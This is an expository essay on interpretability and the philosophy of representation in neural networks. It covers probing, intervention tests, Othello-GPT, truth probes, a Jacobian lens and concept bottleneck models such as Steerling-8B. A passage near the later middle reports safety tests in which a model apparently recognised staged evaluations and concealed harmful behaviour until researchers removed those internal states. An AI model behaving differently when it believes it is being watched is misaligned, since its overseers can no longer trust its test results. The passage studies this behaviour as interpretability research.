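This misses Dennett's position that a system's content depends on which interpretation would work best, whether or not anybody has thought of it. He compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Chairs had centres of gravity before there were physicists, although a centre of gravity is not a part that anyone could remove. A physicist who misplaces a chair's centre of gravity will be wrong about when the chair tips over, and an interpreter who expects Kurt to take his umbrella can be wrong in the same way.

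Sometimes two interpretations work equally well. Davidson thought this was often no worse than measuring temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, which use different numbers for the same facts. Cases where the interpretations seem to conflict are harder, as with the goal of the ball-fetching robot. If the robot would search elsewhere after finding the corner empty, the interpretation that it wants the ball is better. If no test would ever distinguish the two interpretations, Dennett would say that there is no fact about which is right. People who think there must be such a fact will find this hard to accept about a person, though perhaps less so about a robot.

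On Egan's view, content depends on the observer's purposes, and nothing in the frog determines whether it makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet. But no purpose would justify saying that the frog's state represents an asteroid. Egan insists in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies* that purposes only supplement "the objective determinants of content".

Egan gives up original content for brains as well as for networks. This leads to a difficulty that Dennett's appeal to the best possible interpretation avoids more easily. A scientist's purposes are themselves about things, and if they have their content only relative to someone else's purposes, every interpreter seems to need another interpreter. Haugeland's point about the word "horse" was that such explanations have to stop somewhere.

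The difficulty concerns where content ultimately comes from. It matters less to a researcher labelling a network, because nobody doubts that she has purposes of her own. But Egan's view implies that if she reports that the wolf direction is often wrong, she should also say whether she is judging it as a detector of wolves or of snow.

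## How a claim about a network's content is tested

A researcher who labels the direction "snow" needs experiments that could show the label is wrong. Philosophers disagree about where content comes from, but most accept that a representation carries information about something, that the system uses this information, and that the representation can be wrong. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these conditions into tests that researchers can run on a network.

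### Harding's three criteria

In one of Harding's invented examples, engineers have further trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. To check this, she has to show that some pattern of activations represents parts of speech and that it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb here.

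| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The activations carry information about the property | Train a probe on some inputs and see whether it predicts the property on others |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform its task | Make probes for the property less certain, leave probes for other properties alone, and see whether the output gets worse |
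| Misrepresentation | The activations can be wrong about the property | Take an input that the system gets wrong, shift the probes to the true answer, and see whether the output improves |

In the example, the researcher changes the activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, her explanation passes the test.

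The output also has to change in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If a researcher removes the information that the subject is singular, the split should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", she has changed something other than the information about singular and plural.

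A researcher can inspect every weight in the later layers and still not know how those layers extract information about parts of speech. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the later layers, and requires an intervention to affect every probe that could plausibly resemble those layers. Real experiments only approximate these ideal tests. No one can train every such probe, so researchers train several and choose which other properties to hold steady, especially those that appear in rival explanations.

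### Testing the wolf direction

The researcher can use the direction as a simple probe by guessing "yes" whenever it is active. In the album of 400 photographs, she would be right about snow in 370 cases (92.5%) and about wolves in 220 (55%), compared with 50% for a coin toss. So the direction carries a lot of information about snow and very little about wolves.

The test of use is harder, because the direction gives only one number per photograph. She can't lower that number for wolves and keep it the same for snow, so she has to work with the whole layer. Suppose the layer has two units and she fits two linear probes. The wolf score is the first unit's activation, and the snow score is 0.6 times the first unit's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. A score of zero indicates neither presence nor absence. The table gives the values for a photograph of a wolf in snow before and after two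 interventions that remove the wolf information.

| | Activations | Wolf score | Snow score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (5, 5) | 5 | 7 |
| Wolf direction removed | (0, 5) | 0 | 4 |
| Wolf score removed, snow score held steady | (0, 8.75) | 0 | 7 |

The middle row is the first step of iterative null-space projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to remove information, such as a person's gender, from activations. The method trains a linear probe, removes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats both steps on what remains until linear probes fail. Researchers have also used it to test whether a network uses a property.

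Harding objects that the method also changes other properties. In the middle row, the snow score has fallen from 7 to 4. If the classifier loses confidence in "wolf", the researcher may conclude that it was using information about wolves, when it was responding to the weakened information about snow. This can happen whenever the two probes rely on overlapping directions. The method also leaves the probe completely undecided, when the test only requires it to be less certain. And it removes only what linear probes can find. Ravfogel and colleagues themselves showed that a non-linear probe could still recover the property, so a network might still use it.

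*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports part of this criticism. It reports that a single well-chosen projection can stop linear probes from separating the groups, with less effect on the rest of the space than iterative projection. Adding random projections afterwards had the same overall effect as iterative projection, which suggests that the extra rounds mostly do unrelated damage. Harding still accepts iterative projection as coarse evidence, but proposes changing the activations gradually and penalising any change in the output of a probe for another property. In the example, this would lead towards the bottom row.

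Suppose the bottom-row intervention hardly affects the classifier, but lowering the snow score while holding the wolf score steady sharply reduces its confidence in "wolf". That would be good evidence that the classifier uses this layer's information about snow but little of its information about wolves.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher takes a picture of an empty ski slope that the classifier labels "wolf" and lowers the original direction until it is inactive. The classifier then stops answering "wolf". If the direction means "wolf", she has corrected an error. If it means "snow", she has replaced a correct state with an incorrect one, and the answer improved only because later layers treat snow as a sign of wolves. The experiment is the same in both cases, so it can't decide between them. Harding concedes that the criteria explain little about what makes content determinate,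 and that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent when the two can't be changed separately.

The other probes in the layer can still help. If they already indicate that the slope has no wolf, the layer contains no mistake about wolves to correct, and the classifier is wrong because it relies on snow.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that neither representing nor misrepresenting explains anything on its own. But without that criterion, the content "whatever makes this direction active" passes easily, because a probe can predict it perfectly and the network does use it. The paper also objects that Harding ties each claim to one task, which makes the claims less general. This is a real limitation, since a researcher who shows that BERT represents parts of speech when judging grammar needs a further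 test before she can say that it does so when answering questions.

### When the probe has learned the task

The information test is easy to pass. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a language model's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, under the mild assumption that different sentences produce different activations. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and under this assumption none is lost. A powerful enough probe could therefore compute the grammar from the activations, even if the model had done nothing useful.

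Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every distinct word a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. For example, "wolf" might always get label 7 and "snow" label 31. Nothing about English explains the random labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

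| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real grammar but is much better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

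*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* rejects such limits on probes. If the aim is to measure how much information is present, the best-performing probe gives the best estimate, however it works. That is right for measuring the amount of information, but Harding's test of whether the network uses the information needs probes that resemble the later layers, which presumably don't work by looking up a memorised list.

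*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. Its probe scored 74.48% on random labels, so it looked worse than its rivals when judged by selectivity, although other tests had suggested it was better. Activations that identify each word clearly will make any labelling of words easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the probe learned the task on its own.

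Researchers now design controls around the particular shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will correct its answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed the shuffled-label control.

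For the wolf probe, the obvious shortcut is the background, and random labels wouldn't expose it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe with a floor, the score that some simple part of the input already allows, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a researcher can guess "wolf" correctly in 90% of photographs from the background alone, the ceiling is 100%, and the probe scores 92%. The probe has recovered only (92 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 20%, of what was left to find. Garg's method can also show that a probe with a lower score has not recovered a smaller share. In one experiment on artificial data, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. With floors of 0.01 and 0.09, the share recovered rose slightly, from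 78% to 82%. Garg also rechecked four influential claims about language models, concerning geography, Othello boards, truth and the demographics of users. Some held up, while the input text largely explained others.

### A network that learned Othello

The work on Othello-GPT is the clearest case of researchers testing a claim about content, finding support for it, and then correcting it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips them, so a disc can change colour many times.

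*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from lists of moves such as "D3, C5". The lists didn't mention colours, rows or captures, and the network received each square only as one of 60 arbitrary tokens (the four central squares start full, so nobody plays there). One version was trained on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time for the first version, 0.01% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network.

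Memorised games can't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error of about 27% for a network with random weights. Non-linear probes got only 1.7% wrong in the best layer, against about 26% for the random network. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

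"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello used the board state that a probe could read from its activations. The researchers changed one square at a time. For instance, they adjusted the activations in several layers until the probe classified a white disc as black. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game could produce, and which were therefore absent from the training data, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

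By Harding's standards, the result is strong evidence of information and use. It is also indirect evidence that the edits did not change other squares, because stray changes would often have caused further errors in the predicted moves. It is weaker evidence of misrepresentation, since the edits replace a true board with a false one. To test misrepresentation, researchers would start from a game in which the network's board was wrong, correct the board, and see whether the network's moves improved.

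### From "black" to "mine"

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry that a non-linear probe might itself have computed the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues had been looking for the wrong categories, black and white. A linear probe for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, compared with 75% for the best linear probe for black and white.

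Suppose one direction has the value +1 when the disc on E6 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours".

| Player to move | Black disc on E6 | White disc on E6 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | −1 |
| White | −1 | +1 |

The value for ownership of a black disc is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so it can't distinguish black from white by itself. Adding a second value for whose turn it is doesn't help a linear probe, because combining the two is an XOR problem, which no single weighted sum can solve. A non-linear probe can reverse the sign on White's turns. The worry about the original probes was therefore partly right, because they were converting ownership into colour, but the information about ownership came from the network.

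The original interventions worked because the turn is fixed in any one position. When Black is about to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine". Both ways of labelling the discs predicted the same legal moves, so the success of those edits was not evidence for one over the other.

Nanda and colleagues had other evidence for their label. They could flip a disc by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors. Some of the network's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, took information only from every other move, and so from only one player's moves. This gave the network an easy way to compute "mine" and "yours".

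A sharper test would change the network's record of whose turn it is, late enough in its computation that its record of the discs stays the same. The network should then predict the other player's moves if it stored colours, but make the same predictions as before if it stored ownership.

The corrected label suits the game, because the rules for legal moves depend on whose discs are whose and treat the two colours alike. But a programmer writing Othello might well have named the variables BLACK and WHITE. Nanda and colleagues use the case to warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, and they don't suggest that there is always one natural label. If a unit's activation were the square of the distance between two objects, it could be a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

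The network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its board becomes correct. Perhaps simpler clues are enough when few empty squares remain. Editing the board late in the game still changes the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use the board alongside some other method.

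The finding has held up in other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes recover the board even from a one-layer network, and *MetaOthello* (2026) finds "mine", "yours" and "empty" in networks trained on variants of the game and on mixtures of them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board.

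Researchers have also corrected a claim that a network lacked a representation. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues concluded that a transformer trained on routes through Manhattan was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found an accurate map of Manhattan's intersections and streets inside such a network, trained on random walks. Interventions showed that the network's representation of the current intersection favours moves that are legal there. So poor performance on a behavioural test doesn't rule out a representation.

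### Probing for what a model believes

Researchers could check the Othello probes' output for every square against a real board. It is harder to find out whether a language model takes a statement to be true, whatever the statement is about.

One approach is to collect true and false statements and train a probe to separate them. Another, by Collin Burns and colleagues, looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, so it doesn't need labels. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested both approaches and found that the probes generalised badly. Probes that did well on plain statements did poorly on negated ones.

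Suppose a probe learns from "Wolves are mammals" (true) and "Wolves are birds" (false). It can succeed by detecting that "wolves" and "mammals" often appear together. It will then also accept "Wolves are not mammals", because that sentence contains both words.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark replied later that year with simpler and more varied sets of statements, on subjects such as the locations of cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. Probes trained on one subject often worked on another, especially in larger models. Probes improved when they were trained on statements together with their negations, which would be expected if the earlier probes had relied on a feature that correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also changed the models' activations and got the models to treat false statements as true and true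 ones as false.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four requirements for calling something inside a model a representation of its beliefs:

- Accuracy: it should mostly match the facts on subjects that the model can be expected to know about.
- Coherence: its values for related statements should fit together.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
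- Use: it should affect what the model does.

Coherence rules out a probe that gives "Wolves are mammals" 80% and "Wolves are not mammals" 70%, because the two should total 100%. But a probe can easily meet this requirement without any knowledge, by giving 90% to every sentence without "not" and 10% to the same sentence with "not". Herrmann and Levinstein therefore hold that neither coherence nor accuracy is enough alone. Uniformity matters because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers, and they can trust a probe there only if it works the same way as it did on familiar subjects.

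Marks and Tegmark's results do fairly well on accuracy and use, and they give some support for uniformity. But they don't rule out that the direction means "most people would call this true", which would have nearly the same values as truth on simple facts about cities. Popular mistakes separate the two better, though they still leave some ambiguity. As in the wolf and snow problem, a direction that is active for "People can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon" could represent popular opinion, or it could represent truth in a model that has learned the mistake as fact.

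On many accounts of belief, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge, a model could also have beliefs without any internal representation of them.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, has a more ambitious aim, which he calls propositional interpretability. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is so. Finding active directions for "wolf" and "field" doesn't show whether a model believes that a wolf is in the field, wants one there, or is only considering the possibility. Chalmers proposes building a thought logger, a system that would use facts about a model's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to list its attitudes over time. A fuller version would also record the mechanisms behind each attitude and the reasons for it.

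Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, which psychologists cannot do with a person. But to log a model's thoughts, they also need a theory of which computations amount to which attitudes. Current truth probes could at most log beliefs, and only about statements that a researcher has thought to test.

### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method doesn't require researchers to choose the property in advance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) look for internal states that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it does. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average this effect over a thousand texts and use the result to score every token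 in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens give a short list of words for any internal state.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one context. If a direction raises the score for "wolf" by 0.5 in a story, 0.4 in a recipe and 0.3 in a contract, its average effect is 0.4. If it raises the score by 1 in the story but lowers it by 0.5 in each of the others, the average is zero, and the lens does not connect the direction with "wolf".

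When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the answer. In other cases, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or hidden instructions in search results. They report that when they suppressed these states, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. They call the states workspace-like because many processes seem to share them, as in one theory of human consciousness. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

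The interventions are good evidence that the network uses the information. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the related states largely undid the improvement. One weakness is that swapping two words in the lens preserves only the part of the activations at right angles to both words' directions. Information about other properties may overlap with those directions, so Harding's criticism of iterative projection applies here too.

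The evidence on information is weaker. The examples are striking, but to support the claim that a state represents bugs, we also need to know how often "bug" appears for faulty code and for sound code. The lens also labels a state by what it makes the model likely to say, rather than by what produces it. A lens of this kind would probably label the wolf direction "wolf", even on an empty ski slope, because the direction pushes the classifier towards that answer, while a probe would favour "snow". Millikan's theory fits better with the lens and Neander's with the probe, so neither label can settle which theory is right.

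A list of words is also an incomplete record of a model's thoughts. "Fake" and "email" might mean that the model has classified an email as fake, or that it is still evaluating whether the email is fake. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens misses many concepts that take more than one token and gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Space*, a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the basic method more than the wider claims about Claude.

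This method can test for misrepresentation, and safety researchers have a practical reason to use it that way. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" when the model seemed to have recognised that the situation was staged. Removing those states sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. Researchers could test whether the states represent that a situation is staged by looking for real situations in which "fictional" appears and the model acts carelessly as a result. If replacing only that state made the model behave as it normally does when the stakes are real, they would have good reason to say that it had mistaken a real situation for a staged one.

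## Networks trained to use named concepts

The researchers who looked for the board inside Othello-GPT started with the wrong categories, "black" and "white", and others later found the right ones. Engineers can avoid that search by choosing the categories before training and making the network compute with them. They then know what each state is supposed to stand for, just as the programmer of the farmer's alarm knew which state was supposed to stand for wolves. They still have to check whether the trained states actually have those meanings.

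### The case for building concepts in

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She reasoned that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be a copy of the model. Suppose a short list of rules matches SmartCredit's decisions on nine in ten mortgage applications. The rules can't be the program's reasons for the tenth decision, since they give the opposite result, and the program may have reached the other nine on different grounds too.

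*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fidelity gap. It counts a model as intrinsically interpretable if the parts that people can interpret help produce the model's answer, so that changing them changes the answer. A probe fails this test because the network runs the same way without it.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training can produce many networks with almost the same accuracy but quite different workings. An accurate account of one network may therefore describe an accident of its training. If engineers give every network the same list of concepts and route its answers through them, explanations of different networks at least use the same terms. However, shared names don't guarantee that the states behind them respond to the same things, just as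 they didn't for the symbols in the renaming test.

There are also good arguments for post-hoc explanation. An explanation can omit details and still be accurate about what matters, as a road map is. Researchers who intervene on a network also test the network itself, not a simplified copy. Gao and colleagues accept that these methods are more faithful about the particular effects they measure, but object that the findings are too fine-grained to combine easily into an account of the whole model. Shani, who favours designed concepts, grants that post-hoc methods need no change to a model's architecture, so researchers can use them on existing models. Researchers can also use post-hoc methods to discover categories that nobody had thought to list, such as "mine" and "yours".

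Rudin's argument is strongest where a simple model performs as well as an opaque one. A short list of rules can't write an essay, so for language models the realistic alternative is a large opaque network with an interpretable layer near the end.

Shani sorts such designs by where the concepts come from and when engineers introduce them. The concepts may come from human sources, such as a dictionary or a database of facts, or from the model's own representations. Engineers may build them into the training objective, the architecture or the way the model generates text. Changing the objective takes fairly little effort but leaves the architecture opaque. Changing the architecture requires bigger changes to the model, but it gives each concept a place where people can read and edit it.

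### Three concepts and two losses

A concept bottleneck model changes the architecture. It computes its answer in two steps:

c = φ(x)

y = ψ(c)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph. The first part of the network, φ, turns it into a list c of scores between 0 and 1, one for each named concept. The second part, ψ, computes the answer y using only those scores.

For example, suppose the concepts are grey fur, pointed ears and a long muzzle, and ψ computes:

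wolf score = 2 × grey fur + 1 × pointed ears + 3 × long muzzle − 3

A photograph with concept scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gets a wolf score of 1.7, which the standard conversion turns into a probability of 85%. A person who sees that the animal has a short muzzle can change the long-muzzle score from 0.7 to 0, which lowers the wolf score to −0.4 and the probability to 40%. An engineer making the same correction in an ordinary classifier would first have to find where, if anywhere, it represents muzzles.

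Training such a model requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answer, and it minimises a weighted total:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

A common choice for each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. If the photograph shows a wolf with all three features, the concept loss is the average of −ln 0.9, −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.7, or about 0.23, and the prediction loss is −ln 0.85, or about 0.16. λ sets how much the concept loss counts relative to the prediction loss.

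Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its standard form in 2020. They used it to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from concepts such as bone spurs, and to identify birds from features such as wing colour. They reported accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks, and found that it rose when people corrected the concept scores. But Gao and colleagues note that a strict bottleneck often lowers accuracy, because it may discard useful information that no concept on the list covers.

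### What 0.62 and 0.68 can carry

A bottleneck can avoid that drawback in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose every animal in a set of training photographs has a long muzzle. Half are wolves standing in snow, and half are dogs on grass. The correct label for "long muzzle" is then the same for every photograph, so it doesn't help tell wolves from dogs.

One network gives every animal a "long muzzle" score of 0.65. Another gives 0.68 if there is snow and 0.62 if there isn't, and its second part magnifies the difference by computing 100 × (long muzzle − 0.65).

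| | Same score for every animal | Score varies with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Muzzle score for wolves | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Muzzle score for dogs | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Concept loss | 0.431 | 0.432 |
| Probability of "wolf" for wolves | 50% | 95% |
| Probability of "wolf" for dogs | 50% | 5% |
| Prediction loss | 0.693 | 0.049 |

Letting the score vary with snow cuts the network's prediction loss by 0.644 and adds only 0.001 to its concept loss, so training will favour it unless λ is enormous. A person will conclude from a score of either 0.62 or 0.68 that the animal probably has a long muzzle, while the network uses the difference between the two scores to tell snow from grass.

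This is called concept leakage. In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues reported that the concept scores in such models carry information beyond the concepts they name, and that the obvious remedies don't fully remove it. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a state labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. They distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An explanation of the wolf answer can be causally faithful, in that it states exactly how much the muzzle score contributed, without being semantically faithful, because "long muzzle" describes only part of the information in the score.

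One remedy is to round the scores, which turns both 0.62 and 0.68 into 1. That stops this leak, but a network with many concepts could still encode snow through a systematic pattern of small errors, for instance by marking "whiskers" as absent whenever there is snow. Another remedy, which Koh and colleagues used, is to train the two parts separately. The second part then learns from the correct concept labels, where every muzzle counts as 1, so training doesn't reward the first part for encoding snow. In this album, accuracy would fall back to 50%. When the two parts train together, some of the bottleneck's accuracy may therefore come from leakage, and a good score on the main task is no evidence that the network's predictions rely on the named concepts.

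A researcher can check for this leak by pasting the same animal onto snow and onto grass. If the muzzle score changes, it also depends on the background, and its name is incomplete. But she has to suspect that snow matters before she can run the test, just as she did with the unlabelled direction.

### A channel for everything else

Engineers can also give the missing information a route of its own. In a hybrid bottleneck, the answer depends on the named concepts c and on an extra set of unnamed activations z:

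y = ψ(c, z)

This restores accuracy because z can carry information about snow, fur texture or anything else that helps, and it reduces the pressure to hide that information in the concept scores. But it also weakens people's control over the answer through the concepts. Suppose z adds 4 to the wolf score in the earlier example. Correcting the muzzle from 0.7 to 0 now lowers the score from 5.7 to 3.6, and the probability of "wolf" falls only from 99.7% to 97%. Without the side channel, the same correction changed the answer.

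CB-LLM, which Chung-En Sun and colleagues published in 2025, brought this design to language models. For a collection of news articles, they used ChatGPT to define concepts covering world news, sport, business and technology. According to Gao and colleagues, CB-LLM uses adversarial training to keep information about the concepts out of the unnamed channel. A second model learns to predict the concepts from that channel, and training alters the channel until the predictions fail. Without this step, a user could switch off "sport" in the concept layer while the unnamed channel still supplied information about it. A more powerful model might still recover the concepts, a limitation shared by projections that remove a property from activations.

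Concept embedding models represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The list can capture differences in meaning, such as the difference between a river bank and a savings bank. It presumably also allows more leakage, since a single score was enough to carry information about the snow.

### A library that a model wrote

Guide Labs, where Madsen and colleagues work, used a hybrid layer in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The layer has 33,732 named concepts, far more than people could define and label by hand. All figures for Steerling come from Guide Labs.

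The company built its concept library, called Atlas, in five steps:

1. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and an open language model, Mistral-Small, wrote tags for each chunk. A passage about finding rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "how-to" and "streaks".
2. It sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters with similar meanings. "Missing pet" and "missing dog" belong in one cluster.
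3. Mistral scored the clusters for coherence, and the company discarded about 17,000.
4. Mistral gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description.
5. The company merged near-duplicates, using a language model to write the new names.

This left about 33,600 concepts describing what a text is about. The company added 126 labels from fixed lists, covering tone, demographic groups and matters relevant to AI alignment.

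Guide Labs then trained a smaller model, the annotator, on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and used it to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks. Mistral rated the labels on text held back from the annotator's training. On a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 "moderately present", they averaged 2.94, so a typical label names something in the text, but often not the main topic. People who rated small samples from the earlier steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

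Mistral wrote the tags, named the clusters and judged the results, so any mistaken idea it has about a topic could pass through all three stages unnoticed. Guide Labs recognised part of this problem and ran a study with people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words that are unusually common in chunks with that label:

lift = (share of words in chunks with the label) / (share of words in all chunks)

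If "paw" makes up 0.2% of the words in the labelled chunks and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20. Nine people saw only these lists, suggested names, and rated whether the words pointed to a recognisable concept. They found such a concept in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and called 17% incoherent or noisy.

Eight people then rated competing names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names other people wrote averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that Mistral names lists of words at least as well as people do. But the raters did not read the chunks. And the study tested the library, not Steerling, so it can't show what the states in the trained model respond to.

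### A sum that always adds up

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. For each position, the main network produces a list of activations, h, and the concept layer divides it into three parts:

h = named part + unnamed part + residual

Each named concept has a score between 0 and 1 and a learned direction. The named part is the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its score. The unnamed part works the same way, with 101,196 further "concepts" that nobody has defined. The residual is whatever remains of the activations. The model then scores each possible token by a weighted sum of the activations, so the contributions of the three parts add up exactly to the token's score.

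For example, suppose h has two units with activations (4, 3), and the score for the token "wolf" is the first activation plus twice the second.

| Part | Activations | Contribution to "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Unnamed concepts | (2, 0.5) | 3 |
| Residual | (1, 1.5) | 4 |
| Total | (4, 3) | 10 |

The exact total does not show that the named part matters. If we replaced the named part with random numbers, the residual would change to compensate and the sum would still be 10. The residual would also cancel any edit to a concept score unless the engineer held the residual fixed. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the residual could account for most of the output, which would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". Whether the named part matters therefore depends on training.

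Guide Labs trained the model with four losses. The first rewards correct tokens, and the second rewards concept scores that match the annotator's labels. The third trains the unnamed part to supply whatever the correctly labelled concepts leave out, and the fourth penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Guide Labs also dropped the residual at random during training so that the model could not rely on it.

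Guide Labs used a milder version of Koh and colleagues' remedy for leakage. Early in training, the layer used the annotator's labels in place of its own scores, so hiding extra information in the scores could not improve the model's predictions. The company later used the labels only half the time and then phased them out, because no labels are available when people use the model. After that, training the model to predict tokens could again push extra information into the scores, with only the concept loss to counter it.

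That loss is a weak check for two reasons. The annotator labels whole chunks and doesn't specify which words express a concept. The layer's score for a chunk is therefore the probability that the concept appears at least once among the hidden tokens:

chunk score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

If each of 100 tokens scores only 0.01, the chunk score is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The layer can therefore count as having detected "wolves" in a passage even if no single word gives a clear signal.

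The reported loss of 0.002 is also hard to interpret, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The annotator assigned about eight concepts to each chunk in the held-back text. A layer that gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.002 on such chunks. Steerling's layer may do much better on the concepts that matter, but a loss averaged over so many absent concepts can't show it. The share of correct labels among its highest-scoring concepts would be more informative.

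### How much of a prediction has a name

Guide Labs measures "concept contribution", the share of a token's score that comes from the concept layer rather than the residual. The measure uses absolute values so that positive and negative contributions can't cancel. The share was 85.1% after the main training and 89.3% after two further stages.

The 89.3% share counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so named concepts could account for most of a prediction or very little of it. In the two-unit example, the measure would be (3 + 3)/10, or 60%, although named concepts supply only 30%. By the end of training, the layer uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position.

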